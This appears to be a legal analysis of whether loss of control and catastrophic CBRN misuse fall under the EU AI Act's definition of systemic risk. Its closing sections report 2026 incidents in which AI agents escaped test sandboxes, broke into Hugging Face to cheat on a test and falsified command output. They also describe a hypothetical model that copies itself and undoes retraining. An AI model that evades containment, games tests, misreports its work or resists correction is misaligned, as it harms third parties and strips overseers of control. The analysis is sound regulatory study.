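# Whether loss of control and catastrophic misuse count as systemic risks under the EU AI Act

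## What does the AI Act call a systemic risk, and what depends on the answer?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a hiring tool or a chatbot. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. A model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must generally document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks".

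Financial regulators have long used "systemic risk" to mean the danger that one bank's collapse brings down others. The Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, also uses the term but does not define it. The AI Act defines it in Article 3(65), and only that definition applies to AI models.

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns catastrophic misuse and loss of control. In catastrophic misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to cause mass casualties, above all with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), mentions neither, but the European Commission treats both as systemic risks, and so does the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose AI published in July 2025.

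### The definition and its parts

The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page is a single sentence with five elements.

1. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" (the specificity requirement). High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so the yardstick moves whenever a better model appears.
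2. There must be "a significant impact on the Union market". It can come about through "their reach" or through negative effects.
3. The negative effects must touch one of the protected interests: "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
4. The effects must be "actual or reasonably foreseeable".
5. The risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" (the propagation requirement). The value chain is the line of firms and users that runs from the model's maker to those who build on it and use it.

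The definition doesn't mention weapons, autonomy or shutdown, but this proves little, because it also omits disinformation and discrimination. The legislators wrote the definition as a test and put their examples in recital 110, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

The Act defines some of the words in the test. "Risk" means the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. This definition sets no minimum probability, which matters for unlikely but enormous disasters. Article 3 originally contained 68 numbered definitions, but none covers "public security", "the society as a whole", "reach" or "value chain". The closest defined term to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" is "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13), which applies to AI systems, not to models.

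The phrase "having a significant impact" is also ambiguous. It could describe the risk, in which case each risk must itself have a significant impact on the Union market. But "their reach" is plural and "risk" is singular, which suggests that the legislators had the models or their capabilities in mind. It would then be enough for the models to have that impact.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), has not changed since 2024. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the date of the current consolidated text. In Article 3, this law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions of smaller companies. It did not change point 65, nor Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII, which govern the most advanced models. Osborne Clarke's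 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to point 65.

By then the Code of Practice had listed loss of control and catastrophic misuse as systemic risks for a year, and the legislators could have overruled it. Their inaction is weak evidence of approval, because lawmakers can leave something alone without endorsing it, and the Omnibus dealt mainly with delayed deadlines, lighter paperwork, supervision and sexual deepfakes.

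### Classifying a model is not the same as naming its risks

The Act uses "systemic risk" both to classify models and to describe what their providers must deal with. Classification comes first, and a model can be classified with little consideration of the harm it might cause.

Under Article 51, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives in its consolidated form, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). That is a hundred times the 10^23 operations at which, according to the European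 Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language or images will normally count as general-purpose.

A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission under Article 52 within two weeks of crossing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. Unless the company objects, the model is then classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", without anyone having to assess what harm it might do.

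The criteria for a Commission decision, in Annex XIII, are similar. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, and the kinds of input and output. A European Commission explanation mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. These criteria measure size, ability and reach, which can be signs of danger but don't determine which dangers are systemic.

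The meaning of Article 3(65) does matter if the company objects. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model, "due to its specific characteristics", exceptionally presents no systemic risks. To judge that argument, the Commission must have some view of what such a risk is. If it accepts the argument, the extra duties stop when it tells the provider so; if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. But one systemic risk of any kind is enough to defeat the objection, so the Commission could keep the label on a model because of, say, large-scale cyberattacks, without addressing the hard cases of pathogens and runaway agents.

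Under Article 55, a provider's duties depend on which risks count as systemic. The provider of a model labelled as having systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to find and reduce systemic risks. Under Article 55(1)(b) the provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they arise from the model's development, release or use. Because the duty covers "possible" risks, a provider cannot wait for proof before acting. But a harm that could never meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) falls outside this duty, however severe it would be.

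So a model can be classified as having systemic risk for years without anyone settling whether loss of control is legally a systemic risk. The legislators left much of the work of listing these risks to codes of practice, which under Article 56(2) should cover the identification of "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level".

### Two cases to test the definition on

It is easier to test the definition against concrete events than against phrases like "catastrophic misuse". Two invented ones will do.

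In the misuse case, a small group without state backing wants to cause an epidemic. Its members have some laboratory training, but not enough to make a pathogen on their own. They have ordinary access to an advanced model, and with its help they make a pathogen and release it.

In the loss-of-control case, a developer runs its model inside its own systems as an agent that plans and carries out long tasks using software tools. During this work, the model copies itself to computers outside the company, where it keeps running and nobody can shut it down.

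The Act can still apply to loss of control when the AI involved is called an "agent". In its answers to common questions, the European Commission treats agents as covered by the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It adds that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model, and that providers must account for a model's autonomous capabilities in their risk management.

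The control case does have a difficulty of scope that the misuse case lacks. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or enters service, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception. A developer could therefore argue that an escape from its own computers, before any release, is none of the AI Office's business. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.)

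Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks that stem from development, which suggests that development counts in at least some cases. Some internal use also amounts to placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), relying on recital 97, explains that a provider who builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service has normally placed the model on the market. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

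This second reply is weaker for a laboratory that runs the agent only in California, because "putting into service" under Article 3(11) covers a company's own use "in the Union". The problem largely disappears if the developer already sells the same model in the EU. That version of the control case is a better test of the definition in Article 3(65), because an unreleased model first raises the question of whether the Act applies.

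Loss of control is also distinct from misalignment. A model is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. Misalignment can cause loss of control, but either can occur without the other. A misaligned model may be in a test environment where an engineer can easily switch it off. A model may also escape by following instructions exactly, if someone carelessly gives it passwords and tells it to keep a service running at any cost.

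Article 55(1)(b) gives some support for distinguishing a risk from its source, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources". Misalignment fits naturally as a source, so it would be a mistake to test it against the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and reject it because a tendency in a model harms nobody by itself. But a similar worry does apply to loss of control. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so anyone who calls loss of control a systemic risk has to say what the harm is when a model is merely running where it should not be.

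### Which texts bind, and how courts read them

Several kinds of document deal with systemic risk, and they do not have equal authority over what the term means. From strongest to weakest:

1. The articles and annexes of the Act bind everyone. The Commission has power to adjust the computing threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII, but only the legislators can rewrite Article 3(65).
2. The recitals guide interpretation. As *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, they do not bind on their own, though authorities and courts read the articles in their light.
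3. Commission decisions, for instance to designate a model or to fine a provider, bind the company they address. In that practical sense a decision is stronger than any recital. It cannot alter the Act, though, and the EU courts can annul it if the Commission misread the law.
4. The Guidelines of July 2025 set out how the Commission understands the obligations for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission itself describes them as not legally binding and accepts that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also states that it will base its enforcement on them.
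5. The Code of Practice is voluntary. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and those who do not sign must show other adequate means. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus describes codes of this kind as having "limited legal effect" and denies them a presumption of conformity, the legal shortcut by which a company that follows an official standard counts as obeying the law.

Companies work day to day from the two documents at the bottom, but listing a harm in the Code does not make it a systemic risk in law. If the Code and Article 3(65) differ, Article 3(65) takes precedence.

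EU courts interpret an article by looking first at its wording, then at its context (the surrounding provisions and related laws) and purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one part of the Code, follows the same three steps. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, which forbids burdens heavier than the aim requires, and *effet utile*, which favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

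Judges may also consult the drafting history where it helps, and they can compare language versions, since the EU publishes its laws in 24 languages and no version outranks the others. That comparison could help with Article 3(65), because the English text is unclear about what has the "significant impact" and what "can be propagated". Both might be clear in a language whose participles and pronouns agree with their nouns.

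The Act's purpose alone does not settle how broadly to define systemic risk. Article 1 commits the Act to a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, which favours a broad definition. The same sentence commits it to a functioning internal market and to innovation, which a provider's lawyers would cite in favour of a narrower one. Christoph Winter, general editor of the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, says that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI have more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

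### What turns on the answer

If catastrophic misuse counts as a systemic risk, a provider must assess before release whether its model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and must reduce that risk if it does. If loss of control counts, the provider must test whether the model can escape the systems it runs on or resist shutdown, and must guard against it. The AI Office can then demand to see the work. If either risk falls outside the definition in Article 3(65), Article 55(1)(b) does not require the tests for it. Many companies would presumably run them anyway, but the Commission could not punish one that stopped.

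The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million. Refusing a request for information is a separate offence. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

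Some duties would apply even under the narrowest reading of "systemic risk". Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on, which would make it harder for a thief to steal the model and perhaps harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Providers must also report serious incidents, which by definition include a person's death, although legislators wrote that definition for AI systems rather than models. In the misuse case, the developer might well have to report the epidemic, but whether it had to look for the danger beforehand depends on Article 3(65).

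## Do these harms fall under "public security" or "society as a whole"?

Article 3(65) lists the protected interests with an "or", so a harm needs to affect only one of them. In the misuse case, public health is enough, because a group that releases a pathogen and starts an epidemic harms public health under any meaning of the term. The EU's directive on citizens' free movement treats public health as a narrow exception that lets a state restrict travel, and even that exception covers diseases with epidemic potential.

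The term "safety" covers the other weapons. A nerve agent released in an underground station kills and injures people, even though it spreads no disease. The Act does not define "safety" separately. Its original definition of "safety component", still shown on the European Commission's definitions page, refers to the "health and safety of persons or property". The Digital Omnibus has since changed that definition, but the old wording suggests that the legislators of 2024 used "safety" in its ordinary product-law sense of protection from physical harm.

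The vaguer terms "public security" and "society as a whole" hardly matter for catastrophic misuse, because mass casualties would harm a protected interest even if a court read both terms as narrowly as possible. A provider arguing that pathogen risks fall outside Article 3(65) would have to contest another part of the definition.

Loss of control is harder to place, because the harm depends on what the escaped model in the control case does next. If it disables the computers of several hospitals, patients may die, which health and safety also cover. If it only occupies rented servers, the only victim so far is whoever pays for them. Other outcomes fall between these two, with the model disrupting or taking over things that a society relies on without physically hurting anyone. Whether those outcomes count depends on the vaguer terms "public security" and "society as a whole".

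### What "public security" means in EU law

The AI Act does not define "public security", but the term has a history in EU law. The EU treaties have long let member states restrict free movement between them on grounds of public security, and the Court of Justice has had to rule on what governments can count as public security.

The leading case on goods is Campus Oil (72/83, 1984), which Huhta (2023) recounts in *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law*. Ireland had bought its only working oil refinery to keep it open, and required petroleum importers to buy part of their supply there at prices the government set. The importers objected that this restricted trade. The Court accepted Ireland's public security defence, reasoning that a country's institutions, its essential public services and "even the survival of its inhabitants" depend on petroleum, so an interruption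 of supply could seriously affect public security. It also held that a state cannot use the defence for purely economic ends.

The later cases concern people. EU law allows a country to expel someone who has lived there for ten years only on "imperative grounds of public security". The German authorities moved to expel Panagiotis Tsakouridis, a Greek citizen born in Germany, after he was sentenced to six and a half years for dealing drugs as part of an organised group. A German court thought that these grounds covered only threats to the state's existence, its institutions or the survival of the population. In *Tsakouridis* (2010), case C-145/09, the Court of Justice rejected that view as too narrow. It held that public security covers both internal and external security, and that organised drug dealing could become intense enough to threaten the physical security of "the population as a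 whole or a large part of it". The Court left the German judges to decide whether his conduct reached that level.

The Court of Justice's *P. I. v Oberbürgermeisterin der Stadt Remscheid* (2012), case C-348/09, concerned a single offender, an Italian living in Germany who had sexually abused his former partner's daughter for years. The German court asked whether public security covered only threats to the state and the survival of its population. The Court of Justice held that a member state may treat such crimes as a direct threat to "the calm and physical security of the population" if the offender committed them in a particularly serious way. *Restricting Union citizens' residence rights on grounds of public security* (2013), a commentary in the Common Market Law Review, drew attention to how wide this definition is.

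Both expulsion cases concerned "imperative grounds", which the Court described as considerably stricter than the "serious grounds" that apply to people with less protection. If organised drug dealing can meet the stricter test, a deliberately started epidemic falls well inside the ordinary meaning of public security. Campus Oil is more useful for loss of control because it connects public security to institutions and essential services as well as to deaths. A model that escaped human control and shut down a national payment system or power grid would therefore threaten public security even if nobody died.

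### How far that meaning carries over

A provider could object that these cases concern governments citing public security to justify breaking a general rule of free movement, whereas Article 3(65) lists public security among the things that a company's product might harm.

That difference mostly favours a broader reading under the AI Act. The Court interprets "public security" strictly in free-movement cases because every use of it restricts a basic EU freedom. Huhta shows that the Court has become steadily less willing to accept the public security defence since Campus Oil. But in most of the energy cases she describes, the judges still accepted that secure energy supplies were a matter of public security. Governments lost because they failed to prove a threat or because their measures went further than necessary. So the Court has limited states' use of the defence more than it has narrowed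 the meaning of "public security".

Some of the conditions in the expulsion cases also come from elsewhere in the directive. Article 27(2) requires the threat to be "genuine" and "present" and to come from the individual's own conduct. Article 3(65) of the AI Act has a different test, under which "reasonably foreseeable" effects are enough.

The Court of Justice has already treated "public security" this way in other laws. *Sahar Fahimian contre Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2017) concerned an Iranian graduate who wanted to research smartphone security at a German university. Germany refused her a visa, partly because she had studied at a university under EU sanctions for its links to the Iranian military, and partly because it feared that someone in Iran might misuse what she learned. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the Court gave national authorities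 wide discretion and held that a potential threat to public security was enough, provided that they had "a sufficiently solid factual basis". The concern about AI misuse is similar, since a legitimate source of technical knowledge might help someone do harm later.

The Court reasoned similarly about the related phrase "threat to public policy" in the rules on entering the Schengen area. The European Database of Asylum Law's *Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid v E.P* explains that the judges noted the absence of the wording that protects EU citizens from those rules, and allowed the authorities wide discretion. The core meaning of such phrases is therefore likely to stay the same across laws, but the threshold depends on the law in question.

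*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) points out that recital 19 of the EU's regulation on the free flow of non-personal data explains public security in nearly the same words as Tsakouridis. Like the AI Act, that regulation is internal market law. The parallel is imperfect, because public security is an exception there too. Still, it shows that legislators may have the Court's meaning in mind when they write "public security" into a market law.

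Some of the case law on public security cannot carry over to Article 3(65). In P.I. the Court stressed that member states may set their own requirements of public security, which can vary between countries and over time. But a model goes on sale across the whole Union, and its provider needs a single answer for all member states on whether it presents a systemic risk.

A provider could also fairly point out that the legislators left "public policy" out of Article 3(65). This is a third ground in free-movement law, and it reaches further into ordinary crime than public security does. Its omission suggests that "public security" in the AI Act does not cover every offence that a chatbot might make easier, such as small-scale fraud. But this argument gives the provider little help against either test example.

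### What "society as a whole" adds

"The society as a whole" can be read as a catch-all for serious harms that no other term covers, or as a threshold, so that a harm counts only if it affects the whole of society.

The second reading fails on the grammar if it makes "society as a whole" a threshold for the entire list. The phrase follows an "or", as one more interest that can be harmed. If it limited the other interests, an attack that killed thousands of people in one city might not count as a harm to public health, which can't be right. Article 3(65) also addresses scale separately, by requiring a "significant impact" and a risk that can spread "at scale". But "as a whole" must mean something, and it most naturally limits only its own item, so damage to one company or one town is not damage to society as a whole. The phrase would then be a catch-all that covers only broad harms. The nearest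 court ruling, Amazon v Commission, concerns the Digital Services Act, not this definition.

Some serious harms need a catch-all such as "society as a whole" because they don't fit easily under the other categories in Article 3(65). That list omits harm to the environment, although the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious environmental harm. A financial crash would harm millions of people without threatening their physical safety, and Campus Oil makes it hard to bring purely economic damage under public security.

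A quiet loss of control is the most difficult example. Suppose several governments use the same model to assess taxes and pay benefits, and officials notice that it is following rules nobody approved. Nobody dies and the payments keep arriving, but officials try and fail to retrain the model and then to replace it, because it has copied itself throughout their systems and undoes each change.

Public health and safety don't cover this. Public security might, because the case law protects the functioning of institutions. A provider would object that the Court was thinking of institutions that stop working, as they would without oil, and that these still pay people on time. That objection is not very convincing, because a tax office that cannot apply the tax law has stopped functioning in the sense that matters, even if its computers are running. But no free-movement case resembles this one,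 so a court would have to extend the principle.

These harms could also qualify through their effects on fundamental rights. If the model wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person could win in court and still not get paid, because no official can carry out the judgment. They would then have lost the effective remedy that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. Article 3(65) requires only "negative effects" on fundamental rights, which are easier to show than the breach of a legal obligation that the definition of a serious incident requires. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the Act as protecting fundamental rights "including democracy and the rule of law". An elected government that cannot change how its own tax office works has lost some of both.

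"Society as a whole" fits best because everyone is harmed when the public can no longer change the rules it lives under, even if few individuals could point to an injury of their own. But this argument can be too broad. If any loss of collective choice harms society as a whole, dependence on a single cloud company might too, and the rest of the list would become unnecessary. A safer, narrower argument is that society is harmed when its public institutions cannot correct a system that exercises their powers.

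Andrea Palumbo, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, would doubt that a closer reading of the text can settle this. In *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (2025), he describes values such as public security and public health as "politically contested and legally undefined", so that companies and the Commission have very wide discretion over what they mean. He concludes that this discretion raises constitutional problems, which is a separate question from what the words mean. He is right about "society as a whole", which has no settled meaning in EU law. He overstates the case for "public security", on which there are four decades of judgments, although Huhta also calls the concept "politically charged and difficult to define". A term can also have a clear core meaning even if its limits are vague. Public health clearly includes smallpox, for example, even though people disagree about whether it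 includes loneliness or junk food.

If the escaped model in the control case has only kept operating, it has not yet harmed any of the protected interests. It can qualify as a systemic risk only because of harm that might follow, and someone has to show that this harm is reasonably foreseeable.

### The objection that security belongs to the member states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, does not affect the states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A provider might conclude that bioterrorism and runaway agents are a matter for governments and their intelligence services, not the AI Office.

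These harms could threaten national security. In La Quadrature du Net, a 2020 judgment on data retention, the Court of Justice defined national security to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. A deliberate epidemic would fit this definition. The Court distinguishes national security from public security mainly by how serious and specific the threat is, but this distinction is hard to apply in practice, according to the Verfassungsblog article.

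The Act's national-security exclusion depends on why someone supplies or uses an AI system, not on the kind of harm that might result. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has no national-security purpose, and neither does a terrorist who asks it about pathogens. A commercial model therefore stays within the Act's scope even if criminals could misuse it, since otherwise the most dangerous products would go unregulated.

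Under *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a system that serves both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, and so does a military system that someone later uses for "public security purposes". When an army uses a commercial model, the army's use is outside the Act, but the company keeps its duties for the product it sells to everyone else. The military exclusion also refers only to AI systems, while the duties in Article 55 concern models.

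Article 55 obliges a company to examine its own product and does not take over the work of the police or the secret services. In La Quadrature du Net the Court held that EU law still applies when a state imposes duties on private firms in a field that EU law covers, even if the state's aim is national security. Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion in Article 2(3) is already broader than this case law permits, so a court that corrected the exclusion would probably narrow it.

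Another version of the objection is that other laws already deal with these dangers. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, finds that the AI Act covers bioweapons and "intentional rogue AIs" (autonomous systems that people release with destructive goals) only through its general rules on systemic risk. It attributes this partly to the legislators' wish to avoid duplication, since making a bioweapon was a crime long before AI. But the criminal law that punishes attackers does not require a developer to check beforehand whether its model would help them.

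The exclusion probably does cover one loss-of-control scenario. If a company builds an AI system solely for a defence ministry and the system escapes from a military network, the Act is unlikely to apply, even if the system damages civilian hospitals as much as a commercial one would.

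## Is loss of control "reasonably foreseeable", or only hypothetical?

Loss of control can meet the definition in Article 3(65) only through what an escaped model might do next, so whether it qualifies depends largely on how strict a standard "reasonably foreseeable" sets.

Catastrophic misuse passes this test fairly easily. In 1984, members of a sect in Oregon put salmonella on restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, after its attempts to use biological weapons had failed. Neither group started an epidemic, but a provider can hardly argue that another attempt is unforeseeable. How much a model would help such a group matters for the specificity requirement. Loss of control is much harder to show to be reasonably foreseeable, because no escaped AI model has done comparable damage.

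### What the words require

The Act doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable", but it uses the phrase in several places. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside an AI system's intended purpose that "may result" from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, which doesn't require the misuse to be likely. Article 9 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, to analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", and Article 3(65) similarly refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. In both provisions, "reasonably foreseeable" must cover something that "known" or "actual" does not, so a harm can be foreseeable even if it has never happened.

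The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths could be as serious a risk as the certain loss of 100 lives. But a scenario must also meet some minimum level of plausibility, although the Act doesn't specify a number. Otherwise, any severe enough scenario would qualify, however far-fetched, and the word "reasonably" would add nothing.

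"Reasonably foreseeable" is most naturally read as what a competent developer would foresee, knowing the published research and its own test results. The views of the most and least worried researchers don't set the standard.

### Acting before the proof is in

EU courts have long dealt with unproven risks. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a risk while scientists are still unsure how real or serious it is. The leading case, Pfizer Animal Health (T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Regulators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance on to people, so that related medicines would stop working. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged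 the ban in court.

The evidence was incomplete. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that Denmark had based its own earlier ban on a Danish laboratory report. That report acknowledged that there was no acute threat to public health, because Danish doctors did not yet use the related medicines. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition also found no immediate risk in Denmark, and wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people before anyone attempted a full risk assessment. A new study on live rats gave further evidence of such transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) nevertheless upheld the EU ban in September 2002.

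*Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which the Court of First Instance decided the same day about another of the four antibiotics, sets out the same test. Authorities don't have to wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk "become fully apparent", but they cannot act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". Within those limits, the authorities decide how much risk society should accept, and they may consider how severe, lasting, reversible or delayed the harm would be. The judges intervene only if the authorities make a manifest error or misuse their powers, but they require as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

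In Pfizer, the "virtually irreversible" nature of antibiotic resistance counted in the regulators' favour. Irreversibility would also help the Commission's case on loss of control, since in the worst outcome people never regain control. But the Commission would still need evidence of the risk.

Later rulings have kept both parts of this test. In Bayer CropScience v Commission (C-499/18 P, 2021), the Court of Justice upheld restrictions on insecticides suspected of harming bees, and repeated that no one can demand an exhaustive risk assessment while the science is uncertain. In BASF Agro v Commission (T-584/13, 2018), the General Court annulled restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the restrictions' effects.

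### Does precaution govern a definition?

Those cases were about bans and restrictions, whereas Article 3(65) defines a term. The AI Act does not mention the precautionary principle, and the EU treaties mention it only in connection with the environment. The Code of Practice does invoke it, but the code is voluntary and cannot add a principle to the Act.

The treaties' silence on precaution matters little for health and safety. In Alpharma, the court treated health protection as part of every EU policy. In Artegodan (T-74/00, 2002), a case about slimming drugs, the same court called precaution a general principle of EU law that covers public health, safety and the environment, but it did not list public security or democratic institutions. The principle is therefore more useful for addressing the risk that an escaped model disables hospitals than the risk that one quietly takes over a tax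 office.

The Court of Justice has also reviewed legislation against the precautionary principle. In Blaise (C-616/17, 2019), the subject of the case note *Fact or Fiction*, activists on trial for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide regulation was not cautious enough. The Court held that legislators must respect the principle when they write such rules, but found nothing wrong with the regulation. That ruling concerned the regulation's validity, which is a separate question from how to interpret a term in a law.

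Two cases about genetically modified crops come closer to that question, but they support opposite answers. In Confédération paysanne (C-528/16, 2018), French farmers' groups asked whether plants bred with newer gene-altering techniques fell under the EU directive on modified organisms, which exempts some older methods. The Court read the exemption narrowly, partly because a wider reading would conflict with the precautionary principle. It therefore used the principle to decide what a law covered, although that directive is expressly based on the principle. In Fidenato (C-111/16, 2017), Italy had banned a modified maize that the EU had authorised. The relevant regulation allowed emergency measures only against a serious and evident risk, and the Court held that a government could not use the precautionary principle to relax that condition.

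Fidenato helps a provider, because "reasonably foreseeable" is also a condition that the legislators chose, and a court should not dilute it. The provider could also argue that "better safe than sorry" is not a clear enough rule to base fines on, since EU law must be clear enough for companies to foresee how it applies to them, as Alpharma itself confirms.

However, the maize in Fidenato had already passed a full safety assessment, and Italy wanted to override the result. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the dispute is about whether a provider must carry out an assessment at all. Pfizer requires scientific work before a ban, but it would be strange to require the same work before a provider has a duty to do it. This favours a fairly low threshold for counting a harm as foreseeable. If the AI Office later wanted to restrict a model's sale, it would still need stronger evidence under the principle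 of proportionality.

Precaution therefore guides how "reasonably foreseeable" is interpreted, but a harm must still meet that standard. On the most defensible reading, a harm qualifies if current evidence supports a credible way the model could lead to it, even if nobody can say how likely the harm is.

### What happened in 2026

In February and March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to private information about their monitoring. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue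 deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

The companies could withdraw from the exercise without explanation and black out private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. These concessions are more likely to have softened the findings than exaggerated them.

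In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had relaxed the safeguards it uses in its products but still meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the restrictions on internet access, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to cheat on the test.

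METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. In more than 7% of the records, agents had deliberately falsified the output of a command. The falsifications the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. According to Platformer, three researchers worked on the investigation for six days. The investigation's terms excluded the full extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

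The known damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected login credentials. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Its security monitoring issued an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents regained access to the internet. The company then began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the main model's weights, the files that contain what a model has learned.

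Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI says one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. EU courts judge an authority's decision by the facts it had or should have had. If they judged providers the same way, OpenAI could not call a second incident of this kind unforeseeable. Its competitors probably couldn't either, since they can read the same reports.

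Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed shortly after the news broke for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said that the agent had not "gone rogue" but had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. The later reports complicate this, because some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and carried on. Whether the agent was out of control makes little difference for Article 3(65), because a hospital that loses its computers suffers the same harm even if the model responsible was pursuing its assigned task.

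The incident has the same scope problem as the control case. The model behind most of the attack was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt.

Similar behaviour has appeared at other companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites METR as saying that Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had already documented dozens more cases across the major developers in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. It now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

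These incidents are good evidence that advanced models sometimes act outside their instructions, and that developers can take days or weeks to notice. None of them involved lasting or large-scale harm.

### From an escape to a catastrophe

The loss-of-control case requires a model that keeps running beyond its developer's reach. In July the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests, which OpenAI could end. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which an operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". OpenAI was late, but it had not reached that point. The institute's later analysis, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, matches the incident to its list of warning indicators, such as a model acquiring resources without authorisation. These indicators can appear long before control is lost, or even if it never is.

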